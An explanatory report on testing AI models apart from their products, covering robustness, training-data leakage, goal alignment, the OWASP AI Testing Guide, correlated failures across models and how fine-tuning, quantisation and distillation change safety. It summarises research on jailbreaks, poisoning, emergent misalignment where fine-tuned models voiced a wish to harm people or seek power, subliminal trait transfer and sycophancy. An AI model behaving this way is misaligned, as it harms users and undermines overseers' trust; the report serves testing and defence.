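# Testing an AI model itself: robustness, leakage of training data and alignment with intended goals

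## What it means to test a model apart from its deployment

Model-level testing means examining a trained AI model apart from the product around it. Testers check whether the model withstands hostile or unfamiliar input, whether its outputs reveal its training data, and whether it keeps to the goal its developers intended. The field draws on machine learning, computer security and statistics. Much of the current work concerns large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

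### Weights, training and outputs

A present-day AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers combined with the input layer by layer to produce an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights. A program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use it, for instance, to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them.

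A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability might fall on "Paris". A sampling step then picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This step sometimes picks a token other than the most probable one, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The temperature setting controls how often it does so.

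The loss is the number that measures the error. For a language model it is normally −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed a little. Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient:

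θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Testers still use the loss and its gradient after training. An unusually low loss on a record suggests that the record was in the training data. An attacker can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which shows what small change to an image or a prompt would raise the loss fastest.

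### Model, system and deployment

Trained weights produce no output until someone supplies a prompt and a way of sampling, and most products add much more. "Model" here means the trained weights together with the procedure that turns them into outputs. A system is a model plus the prompts, document retrieval, tools, filters and interface that surround it in use. A deployment is a system in use by particular people, for a particular purpose, under particular oversight.

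Math tests show why a model should be distinguished from its deployment. Suppose a tester gives a language model the same word problems three times. The first time, the prompt demands an immediate answer. The second time, it asks for written reasoning before the answer, and the third time, the model can also use a calculator. The scores will usually differ, sometimes by a lot, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Written reasoning helps because each step becomes input for the next. The calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes, so the remaining errors are mostly in setting up the problem. A table that lists one of these scores with only the model's name omits how the model was prompted and whether it had a calculator, both of which affect the score.

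Official definitions have not separated AI models from AI systems very well. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Most of the regulatory definitions go back to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which has changed its own wording. In 2022 it described a model as a representation of a system's environment, and in 2024 as a core component that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. The European Union's AI Act places different duties on the providers of models and of systems but does not define "AI model", according to the paper's conference abstract.

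Sun and colleagues propose that a neural network model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs. This report uses the terms in much the same way. The OECD's 2024 text adds that the parameters usually stay fixed after the build phase. If they do, someone who tests the model in March and a customer who uses it in June are dealing with the same model, even if the company has changed the interface in between.

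### The three properties

Robustness means that a model's behaviour holds under hostile or unfamiliar input. Hostile input comes from an adversary who deliberately alters an image or a prompt to make the model err. Unfamiliar input can arise without an adversary, as when a model trained on scans from one make of machine is given scans from another. A model can do well on one kind of input and badly on the other, so a single robustness score is of little use without a description of the inputs.

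Privacy leakage is what a model's outputs reveal about the records in its training data. In the mildest case, an outsider can tell that a particular person's record was in the dataset, which is already serious if the dataset lists patients with some disease. At worst, the model outputs the record itself. A chatbot that repeats a document its operator uploaded has also disclosed something, but that doesn't count as privacy leakage here because the document was not stored in the model's weights.

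A model is aligned with its intended goal if it pursues that goal rather than something that merely correlated with it in training. For example, a company that wants a support assistant to solve customers' problems might train it on customers' ratings and get one that is good at sounding reassuring. The two goals would score almost the same on the training data, so a test has to construct situations in which they lead to different behavior. It also has to examine what the model tends to do, as well as what it can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction, calling these tendencies "propensities" and listing alignment with human values among them.

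### In what sense a property can be intrinsic

A model produces no output without an input, so any test that looks at outputs depends on the prompt and settings used, even if the prompt is empty and the temperature is zero. Such a test can't measure something "intrinsic" to the model or "independent of deployment" in the literal sense, although people often describe model-level tests that way.

A test result can be written as R(θ, c), where θ is the model's weights and c is everything else: the prompt, the sampling settings, any tools, and the judge, meaning the person or program that decides what counts as a failure. A model-level test holds c fixed and reports it, so if two models score differently under the same c, the difference comes from the models. This makes the result only partly independent of c, because a prompt format may suit one model better than the other, and the ranking may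 change under a different c. The obvious remedy is to run the test with several versions of c and publish the spread of scores.

In a strict sense, the mapping from every possible input to its output probabilities is intrinsic to a model, because it belongs to the weights and is the same in every product that uses them unaltered. Nobody can write out the whole mapping, so testers sample it at chosen points and argue about whether they chose well.

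"Intrinsic" can also refer to what a model's weights make possible, regardless of the system around them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, applies this idea in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition covers models that could, for example, substantially lower the barrier to making biological weapons, even if the provider ships them with technical safeguards against such use. In this sense, the quantity to measure is the highest value of R that anyone can reach by varying c, and a test under one polite prompt gives only a lower bound on it.

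Burnell and colleagues doubt that testing the model in isolation will remain worthwhile. Developers often do not disclose how their systems work, the components may not separate cleanly, and results for a bare model would not represent a product that has tools and instructions. They would rather evaluate the whole system, but they admit that the intelligence credited to a model would then depend on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

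The objection holds for forecasting. Anyone who wants to predict how a product will behave should test the product, and a model-level result cannot by itself establish that a deployed system is aligned. The objection is much weaker when the aim is diagnosis, as another of their examples shows. If a system can search the internet, a test meant to measure its memory for historical events measures its searching instead. A tester who wants to know what the weights have retained about a private person has the same problem, and can solve it only by removing the search tool.

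### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

The closest thing to a common checklist is the *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit known for its free software security standards. Version 1 was published on 26 November 2025. The guide's premise is that ordinary security testing, which looks for code flaws and unauthorised access, misses much of what goes wrong with AI, because models learn, generalise and fail in non-deterministic ways.

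The guide divides its tests into four layers. Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, a walk-through on a security blog, lists 14 tests for the application layer, 7 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. OWASP doesn't group the seven model tests, so the last column below matches each to the nearest of the three properties.

| Model test | What the tester tries to find out | Property |
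|---|---|---|
| Evasion attacks | Whether crafted input makes the model err | Robustness |
| Runtime model poisoning | Whether someone can corrupt the model while it is in operation | Robustness |
| Poisoned training sets | Whether tampered training data has changed the model's behaviour | Robustness |
| Membership inference | Whether the model's behaviour shows that a given record was in the training data | Privacy leakage |
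| Inversion attacks | Whether outputs let someone reconstruct features of the training data | Privacy leakage |
| Robustness to new data | Whether performance holds on data unlike the training data | Robustness |
| Goal alignment | Whether behaviour keeps to the intended goal | Goal alignment |

For every test in the guide, the tester defines an objective, executes the test, interprets the response and then recommends a remedy. According to Hacker Noob Tips, the guide does not prescribe particular tools. This makes it usable across very different models, but two teams following it can use attacks of very different strength and report different results for the same weights.

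OWASP places some tests in surprising categories. Model extraction is among the application tests, and training-data exposure is among the data tests. Model extraction here means copying the model, not extracting its training data. *AI security testing*, a separate OWASP resource, calls the theft of a model's parameters or functionality model exfiltration, and notes that the thief can use the replica to work out attacks on the original. Although this threat directly targets the model, classifying it as an application test is defensible because an attacker would typically copy a model through an application's interface. Training-data exposure is also hard to classify, because the data may leak from a badly protected file or from the model's weights.

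Poisoning is also split, with poisoned training sets treated as a model matter and poisoned fine-tuning data as an infrastructure matter, although both change the model's weights. Another OWASP standard groups these tests differently. Its chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* covers evasion, inference, extraction and poisoning together with alignment testing. The boundary of "model testing" is therefore partly convention, and a tester who has found a specific fault does better to identify the component that produced it than to decide which heading it belongs under.

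### A worked example: the leaked phone number

Suppose a customer asks an insurance company's chatbot how to reach a claims adjuster, and the chatbot replies with the adjuster's private mobile number. The customer would see the same reply whichever of four sources the number came from. It could have come from the retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches and from which it copies passages into the prompt. It could have come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, or from the conversation history, which may include notes saved from earlier sessions. Or it could be in the weights, if the model memorised it from a training text.

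OWASP's guide has separate entries for sensitive data leaks, prompt disclosure, training-data exposure and runtime exfiltration, and this incident could belong to any of them. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers output testing and component testing separately. Output testing would catch the leak, but finding its origin requires testing the components.

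The tester wants to learn whether the weights alone can produce the number. The tester fixes the model version, the wording of the question and the sampling settings, then asks the question 100 times in the complete system and counts how often the number appears, say 40 times. The tester then removes the retrieval store, the system prompt and the conversation history in that order, asking another 100 times after each removal. Each component stays out for the rest of the test. If the tester put each one back before removing the next, a number that was in both the store and the system prompt could still appear after every removal, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it came from the weights.

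After the last removal, only the question, the minimal formatting the model needs, and the weights are left. If the number still appears, it probably came from the weights, but it could also be a lucky guess. If all the company's mobile numbers share everything but the last two digits, a model that had learned the pattern would guess the right one about once in 100 tries. With seven unknown digits, the chance is one in ten million. A simple control is to ask for the number of an invented employee, because a model that readily supplies one is making numbers up.

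A leak that stops partway through the removals is harder to interpret. If it stops when the retrieval store is removed, the tester should search the store for the number. If an old staff list contains it, the store was a source, but the weights may hold a second copy, and the tester has to finish the removals to find out. If the store does not contain the number, something in it served as a cue, perhaps a page with the adjuster's name and office address that resembled the original training text, and the number itself came from somewhere else, quite possibly the weights. The model may then not give the number when asked the bare question, even though the weights retain it, so the tester should put the cue back by hand, with everything else still removed, and ask again. Zero leaks in 100 tries is weak evidence in any case, because a model with a true leak rate of 2 per cent would produce that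 result about 13 per cent of the time.

Courts and regulators have had to deal with problems in both AI models and the systems built on them. In a Chinese case discussed by Sun and colleagues, the court convicted the developers of the companion app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them, not with the underlying model, because components of their system had elicited the output. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, GPT-3.5, and let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosure mechanisms. Those remedies applied to the service and not to the model, where, as Sun and colleagues observe, the data may already have been embedded.

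The insurance company faces the same choice. If the number came only from the staff list, deleting one line solves the problem. If it is in the weights, the company can filter the chatbot's outputs, but this adds a safeguard to the system without changing the model. Removing the number from the model requires changing the weights, which a company that rents its model from another firm usually cannot do.

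## Why a flaw in a model reaches the products built on it

Many companies that sell AI products rent the model from another firm, or download one whose weights are public and adapt it. A flaw in one model's weights can therefore appear in many products whose makers never saw the training data.

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks. They also gave an early statement of this idea, warning that a foundation model's defects are "inherited by all the adapted models downstream". This was a prediction, not an experimental result, and elsewhere in the paper they wrote only that AI systems "might" inherit the biases of a few models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is similarly cautious, stating that faults in a widely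 used model "can" propagate to the applications that depend on it.

### The argument and its premises

The full argument needs four premises:

1. Many products use the same weights.
2. The flaw lies in those weights and not in something around them.
3. Whatever each company later does to the weights leaves the flaw in place.
4. The product lets the triggering input reach the model and lets the bad output reach someone.

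If the first three hold, every product carries the flaw, but a product shows it only if the fourth holds as well. Suppose a model has memorised a private phone number. A chatbot built on it may recite the number. A program that uses the same model to sort letters, and can return only one of six department names, carries the number but cannot reveal it. If the program's maker later adds a box in which the model explains its choice, the number may appear even though the weights haven't changed.

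Removing the system's components one at a time, as in the insurance example, tests whether the flaw lies in the weights. It is harder to establish how many products share those weights. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) traced 52,227 releases on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, to 299 base models, with the top 15 accounting for 85.8 per cent. The leading entries, such as Llama and BERT, are families that each include several sets of weights, so releases counted under one entry do not all share identical weights. The count stops in March 2024 and leaves out products that rent a closed model.

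### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose that 50 products each have a 1 per cent chance of failing this year. The expected number of failures is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 whether or not they have a common cause, because expected values add up regardless of dependence. The other probabilities differ enormously:

| | Independent causes | One fully shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
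| Chance that no product fails | 60.5% | 99% |
| Chance that all 50 fail | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1% |

More years pass without any failures when the products share a cause of failure than when they fail independently, which makes the risk easy to overlook. Even if only half of each product's risk comes from the shared flaw, the chance that all 50 fail is still about 0.5 per cent.

Safeguards make a bigger difference. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1 per cent chance that the shared weights contain a serious flaw, and that each of the 50 products has an independent, even chance of blocking it. It is then almost impossible for all 50 to fail, but there is still a 1 per cent chance that about 25 will. The chance that many products fail at once is therefore more useful to a regulator or an insurer than the chance that all of them do.

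### Different models often make the same errors

Keeping a backup model from another provider may not protect a company from shared failure, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

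Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related.

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so two models can give the same wrong answer without sharing an internal fault. Whatever the cause, a second model is no use as a backup on questions where it makes the same mistake as the first. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per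 cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them, or 3.3 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11 per cent. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model from each provider, so buying from several providers does not by itself show that the models fail independently.

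### Monoculture without a malfunction

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can worsen decisions even when the algorithm works as intended and is more accurate than the alternative.

In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. An equally accurate independent ranking would be more useful to that firm because it would provide a new assessment of the remaining candidates.

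At a certain level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own human evaluator. A rival with a more accurate ranking leaves worse candidates behind, so both firms would do better on average if both used humans. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet together they still hire worse people than they would if the algorithm didn't exist. The theorem requires two conditions on the errors in rankings, which formalise the ideas that a firm benefits from an independent evaluation and from a rival with a less accurate ranking.

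Testing a single model can't reveal this harm, because the harm comes from the number of users. Its size in practice is uncertain. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. With unrelated random rankings, 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would get none. Some of the excluded applicants may have suited none of the jobs.

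In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and applicants chose among their offers. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they ranked higher, but firms became less likely to hire the best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it analysed, but left the question open for other theoretical models of monoculture.

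### Whether flaws survive later training

Companies often fine-tune a model before they release a product, which could remove the flaw. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). Jailbreaks are inputs that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The researchers took 75 base models with one billion parameters each, three for each of 25 training datasets. They made two safety-trained versions of each base model, changing only the order of the training examples, and measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

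The correlations below compare these rates prompt by prompt and are corrected for sampling noise. A prompt "works reliably" if the model refuses it at most one time in ten.

| What two models have in common | Correlation | Chance that a prompt that works reliably on one does so on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same base weights | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate initial training | 0.811 | 60.9% |
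| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Weaknesses seem to pass between models through shared weights far more than through shared training data. Two models trained separately on the same data were nearly as different as two trained on different data. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated one training run with the same random seed, the correlation with the original was only about 0.84. The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

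The automatic judge in this experiment missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53 per cent, but a check of its labels reduced this to 28 per cent. Human labels on four of the models still showed the advantage of shared weights, though a smaller one.

These results suggest that models inherit flaws from their base model, but the test conditions made this easier to find. Models with the same base weights also had the same later training apart from the order of examples, whereas two companies would normally fine-tune on different data for different tasks. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that situation. It found that models fine-tuned for various tasks shared the weaknesses of their own base model more than those of unrelated models. A flaw found in a base model is therefore a good reason to check derived products for it, but does not prove that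 they have it.

### Why good results are easier to lose

Later training removes a flaw only if it corrects the output for every input that triggers it, whereas one new bad output is enough to invalidate a clean test result. Ordinary fine-tuning also does nothing to protect earlier good behaviour. If the new dataset consists of maths problems, the loss measures only errors on maths problems, so the model can become less likely to refuse dangerous requests without any increase in the loss.

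Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened the safety training of the models of the time, though less than harmful data did. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises later work in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged safety. Screening the data for harmful content can't prevent this, because the data contains none. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, made two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, substantially less safe. A method that preserved the internal structure behind refusals kept much more of the original safety.

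Fine-tuning can also create new faults unrelated to the new data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on programming answers that contained security holes. The resulting model's answers to questions unrelated to code sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish for power. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that such answers occurred at a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6 per cent figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was.

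In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect, so the cause was the content of the data, not fine-tuning itself.

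Many models do not show this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds, and compared each with a version fine-tuned on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three other models did with one. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the new coding skill.

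Both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, but smaller models can also become misaligned when fine-tuned on some datasets. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment by training on about 200 harmless examples. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three mitigations lowered the rate of misalignment but left some that appeared only in certain contexts. A tester who only repeats the original questions after a repair could miss this remaining misalignment.

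### Compression

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware. With three bits, a number can take only eight values. This rounding slightly changes every layer, and its effect on safety varies. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that a model quantised to three bits showed bias on 6 to 21 per cent of the test items where it had previously shown none. But earlier studies cited in *Silent Alarm* (2026) found that compression can also make a model more likely to refuse, and that moderate four-bit compression sometimes preserves good behaviour.

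Some compression does not change the weights. While a language model writes, it keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and the operator can store that cache at lower precision. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 11 models. Safety behaviour collapsed abruptly, at six bits for one model and only at two for another. Perplexity, a common measure of language quality computed from the average loss, did not reveal the collapse. The cache is part of the procedure that turns weights into outputs, so lowering its precision changes the model as defined here, even if the weights file is identical.

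### Distillation and subliminal learning

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the outputs contain a visible fault, the student may copy it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also pick up traits that no reader would see in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They filter out any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a student model on the remaining lists without showing it this instruction. In some cases, the student then names the cat much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

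LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap and common form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, r is their rank and α scales the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

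It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student, trained with the Qwen model's default prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under that prompt but in 12.9 per cent under an empty one, with the same weights. The baseline was 8.9 per cent. A tester who used only the empty prompt would have missed most of a trait that customers would see under the default prompt.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, likewise found that the effect was usually absent when all the weights could change. They could produce strong transfer by using LoRA or by explicitly penalizing large weight changes, and more data strengthened it. This is only partly reassuring, because many companies fine-tune with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose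 method is not public, so LoRA may or may not explain those results.

Traits transfer best between closely related models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models than within the same one. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) found that a small image classifier learned to recognise digits from a teacher's outputs on pure noise, provided both had started from the same weights. Complex traits are harder to transfer. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the usual method transferred a simple preference in only one of four models and failed for a statement such as "AI is superior to humans". The evidence shows that reading the training data can't rule out an inherited trait, but it does not show that distillation routinely passes on dangerous goals.

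### When to test again

| Change | What happens to earlier model-level results | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt, document store or filter | They still hold for the settings under which the tester obtained them | The whole system |
| Fine-tuning, even on harmless data | Refusals may weaken and unrelated behaviour may change | Robustness, goal alignment, and leakage of both old and new training data |
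| Compression of the weights or the key-value cache | They may fail at the new precision | The model at the precision that customers will use |
| Distillation | They belong to the teacher, not the student | The student in full, including any known faults of the teacher |
| Training again from scratch, even on the same data | Most specific weaknesses may differ | The new model in full |

A sensible retest starts with the original model's known failures, since these are the most likely to remain. The tester then repeats the inputs that the original handled well, under the same settings, and compares the results item by item. If a model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts before fine-tuning and a different 50 afterwards, its failure rate is 5 per cent both times, so a tester who compared only the rates would miss both the 50 fixes and the 50 new failures.

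## Setting up the test: the object, the access, the attacker and the number of trials

A tester can compare a retest with the original test only if both used the same settings. The result also depends on how much of the model the tester could see, which attacker the test imitated and how many trials it included. These choices are hard to reconstruct afterwards, so testers should make and record them before sending the first prompt.

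### The configuration record

The configuration record describes the weights θ and the test conditions c in enough detail for another team to repeat the test. For a language model, it needs at least these entries:

| Entry | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The dated release or a checksum of the weights file, the numerical precision, and the company that runs the model | A name such as "latest" may point to different weights next month |
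| Prompt | The full system prompt and the formatting around the user's message | A trait may appear under one system prompt and not another |
| Sampling | The temperature and the maximum length of an answer | A low limit can cut off an answer before the harmful part, so that it counts as safe |
| Reasoning budget | How many tokens the model may write before its answer | The same weights can score differently with more reasoning |
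| Tools | Each tool, its permissions and any stored memory | A search result can pass for memorised data |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and what happened to blocked requests | The model gets credit for a filter's refusals |
| Judge | Its version, instructions and error rates | A new judge can change the failure rate when the model hasn't changed |

Identifying the exact version being tested matters most before a release, when developers are still changing the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may change so much in its last few weeks of development that outside testers examine a version quite different from the one customers get.

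Many testers set the temperature to zero to make results repeatable, but this can hide failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question 40 per cent of the time at the product's usual temperature, and a safe one otherwise, a test at temperature zero will show only the safe answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that setting the temperature to zero can also make an average score less precise. His example is a set of true/false questions on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. He advises against changing the temperature unless the tester wants to study the model at the new temperature.

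### Filters that look like part of the model

Most outside testers reach a model through an API, an interface through which one program sends prompts to another and receives the outputs. A company can put safeguards behind the API, and the tester may not know they are there. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) gives a simple formula for this, here slightly shortened:

y′ = G(M(x))

A guardrail checks or changes a model's output before the user sees it. Suppose the model complies with 40 of 100 dangerous requests and the guardrail blocks 38 of those 40 answers. A tester who sees only the final output will count two failures and report a failure rate of 2 per cent. That is correct for the model and guardrail together, but the rate for the model alone is 40 per cent, which is what anyone who obtains the weights without the guardrail will face.

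Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of its developer documentation, describes how this works for recent Claude models. Safety classifiers can decline a request, separately from the model's own decision to refuse. The API then returns a normal response, not an error, with a field that marks the refusal. A test script that reads only the text would find nothing harmful and might record a safe answer from the model. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that such a refusal typically scores zero, just like a failure at the task. This makes the model look incapable in a test of dangerous skills and makes its weights look robust in a jailbreak test. The software has a setting that reports these refusals as errors instead.

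Customers can also have the API pass a declined request to another Claude model. Later requests in the same conversation may then go straight to the second model for about an hour. Each response names the model that answered, and a tester who doesn't save that name could attribute a long series of answers to the wrong model.

Sometimes the switch isn't visible. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 would silently pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Researchers learned this from the model's 319-page system card, which describes Anthropic's safety testing. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible.

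A company that hosts someone else's model might also substitute a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats detection as the statistical problem of deciding whether the outputs come from the advertised model's probability distribution. This is hardest when the company uses the substitute for only some answers, since no single answer reveals it. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that needs only the returned text. The method raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time on each of 26 honest services. When one answer in ten came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. This is useful for catching a dishonest host, but a tester who needs to be sure which weights are running should run them directly or get the host's logs.

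A tester also learns little from outputs alone about why a guardrail failed to act. In the experiments of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two guardrails that could read only text never blocked anything because of an image, since the test software dropped the images before calling them. A tester who saw only the results could not have told whether the guardrails had ignored the images or never received them.

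The cleanest solution is for the developer to switch off the safeguards, as OpenAI did for a British government test in 2026. Running the same prompts with them on and off shows how much they contribute. If the developer won't switch them off, or won't say whether they exist, the tester should report the results as a test of the system, not of the model alone. OWASP recommends sending attacks through the system's API so that its filters are included, which suits a test of a product but not one of the model's weights.

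### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which tests each level of access allows. The table below follows that scheme, with some privacy tests added.

| The tester can see | Common name | Tests that this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Black-box | Fixed test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search by trial and error, attacks developed on another model |
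| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Attacks guided by small changes in probability, membership inference from the loss |
| Weights, activations and gradients | White-box | Gradient-based attacks, changes to the model's internal state, study of its internal workings, fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities |
| Training data and development records | Outside-the-box | Searches for private or tampered records, checks on whether an output copies a training text |

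Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. Each of the first three levels includes the ones above it, but access to training data is separate. An auditor may be allowed to search the data without seeing the weights, or the reverse.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can find failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Black-box testers also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. They give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can compare the answers that a model gives to self-described conservatives and liberals. A white-box tester can also train a classifier on the model's activations to guess which kind of user is talking. If attempts to train one fail, the model probably isn't adapting its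 answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a series of balanced answers, though a better classifier might still succeed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works for any kind of model, exposes fewer of the developer's secrets and shows how the AI system would behave in practice. The last advantage disappears if the API treats testers differently from customers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) argues instead that only access to a model's internals can reveal harmful capabilities independently of deployment. That claim is slightly too strong, since activations depend on the prompt as much as outputs do. But a tester who has the weights can choose every part of c and try inputs and modifications that no current product allows.

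The names of the access levels are not standard. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning in the white-box category, or in a variant where the tester can run any procedure on the weights but can't copy them. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts it as outside-the-box. A test report should therefore list what the testers could do, because "grey-box access" alone is ambiguous.

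*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside testers often get only an API, at the developer's discretion. They also get little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. So short a period is usually enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

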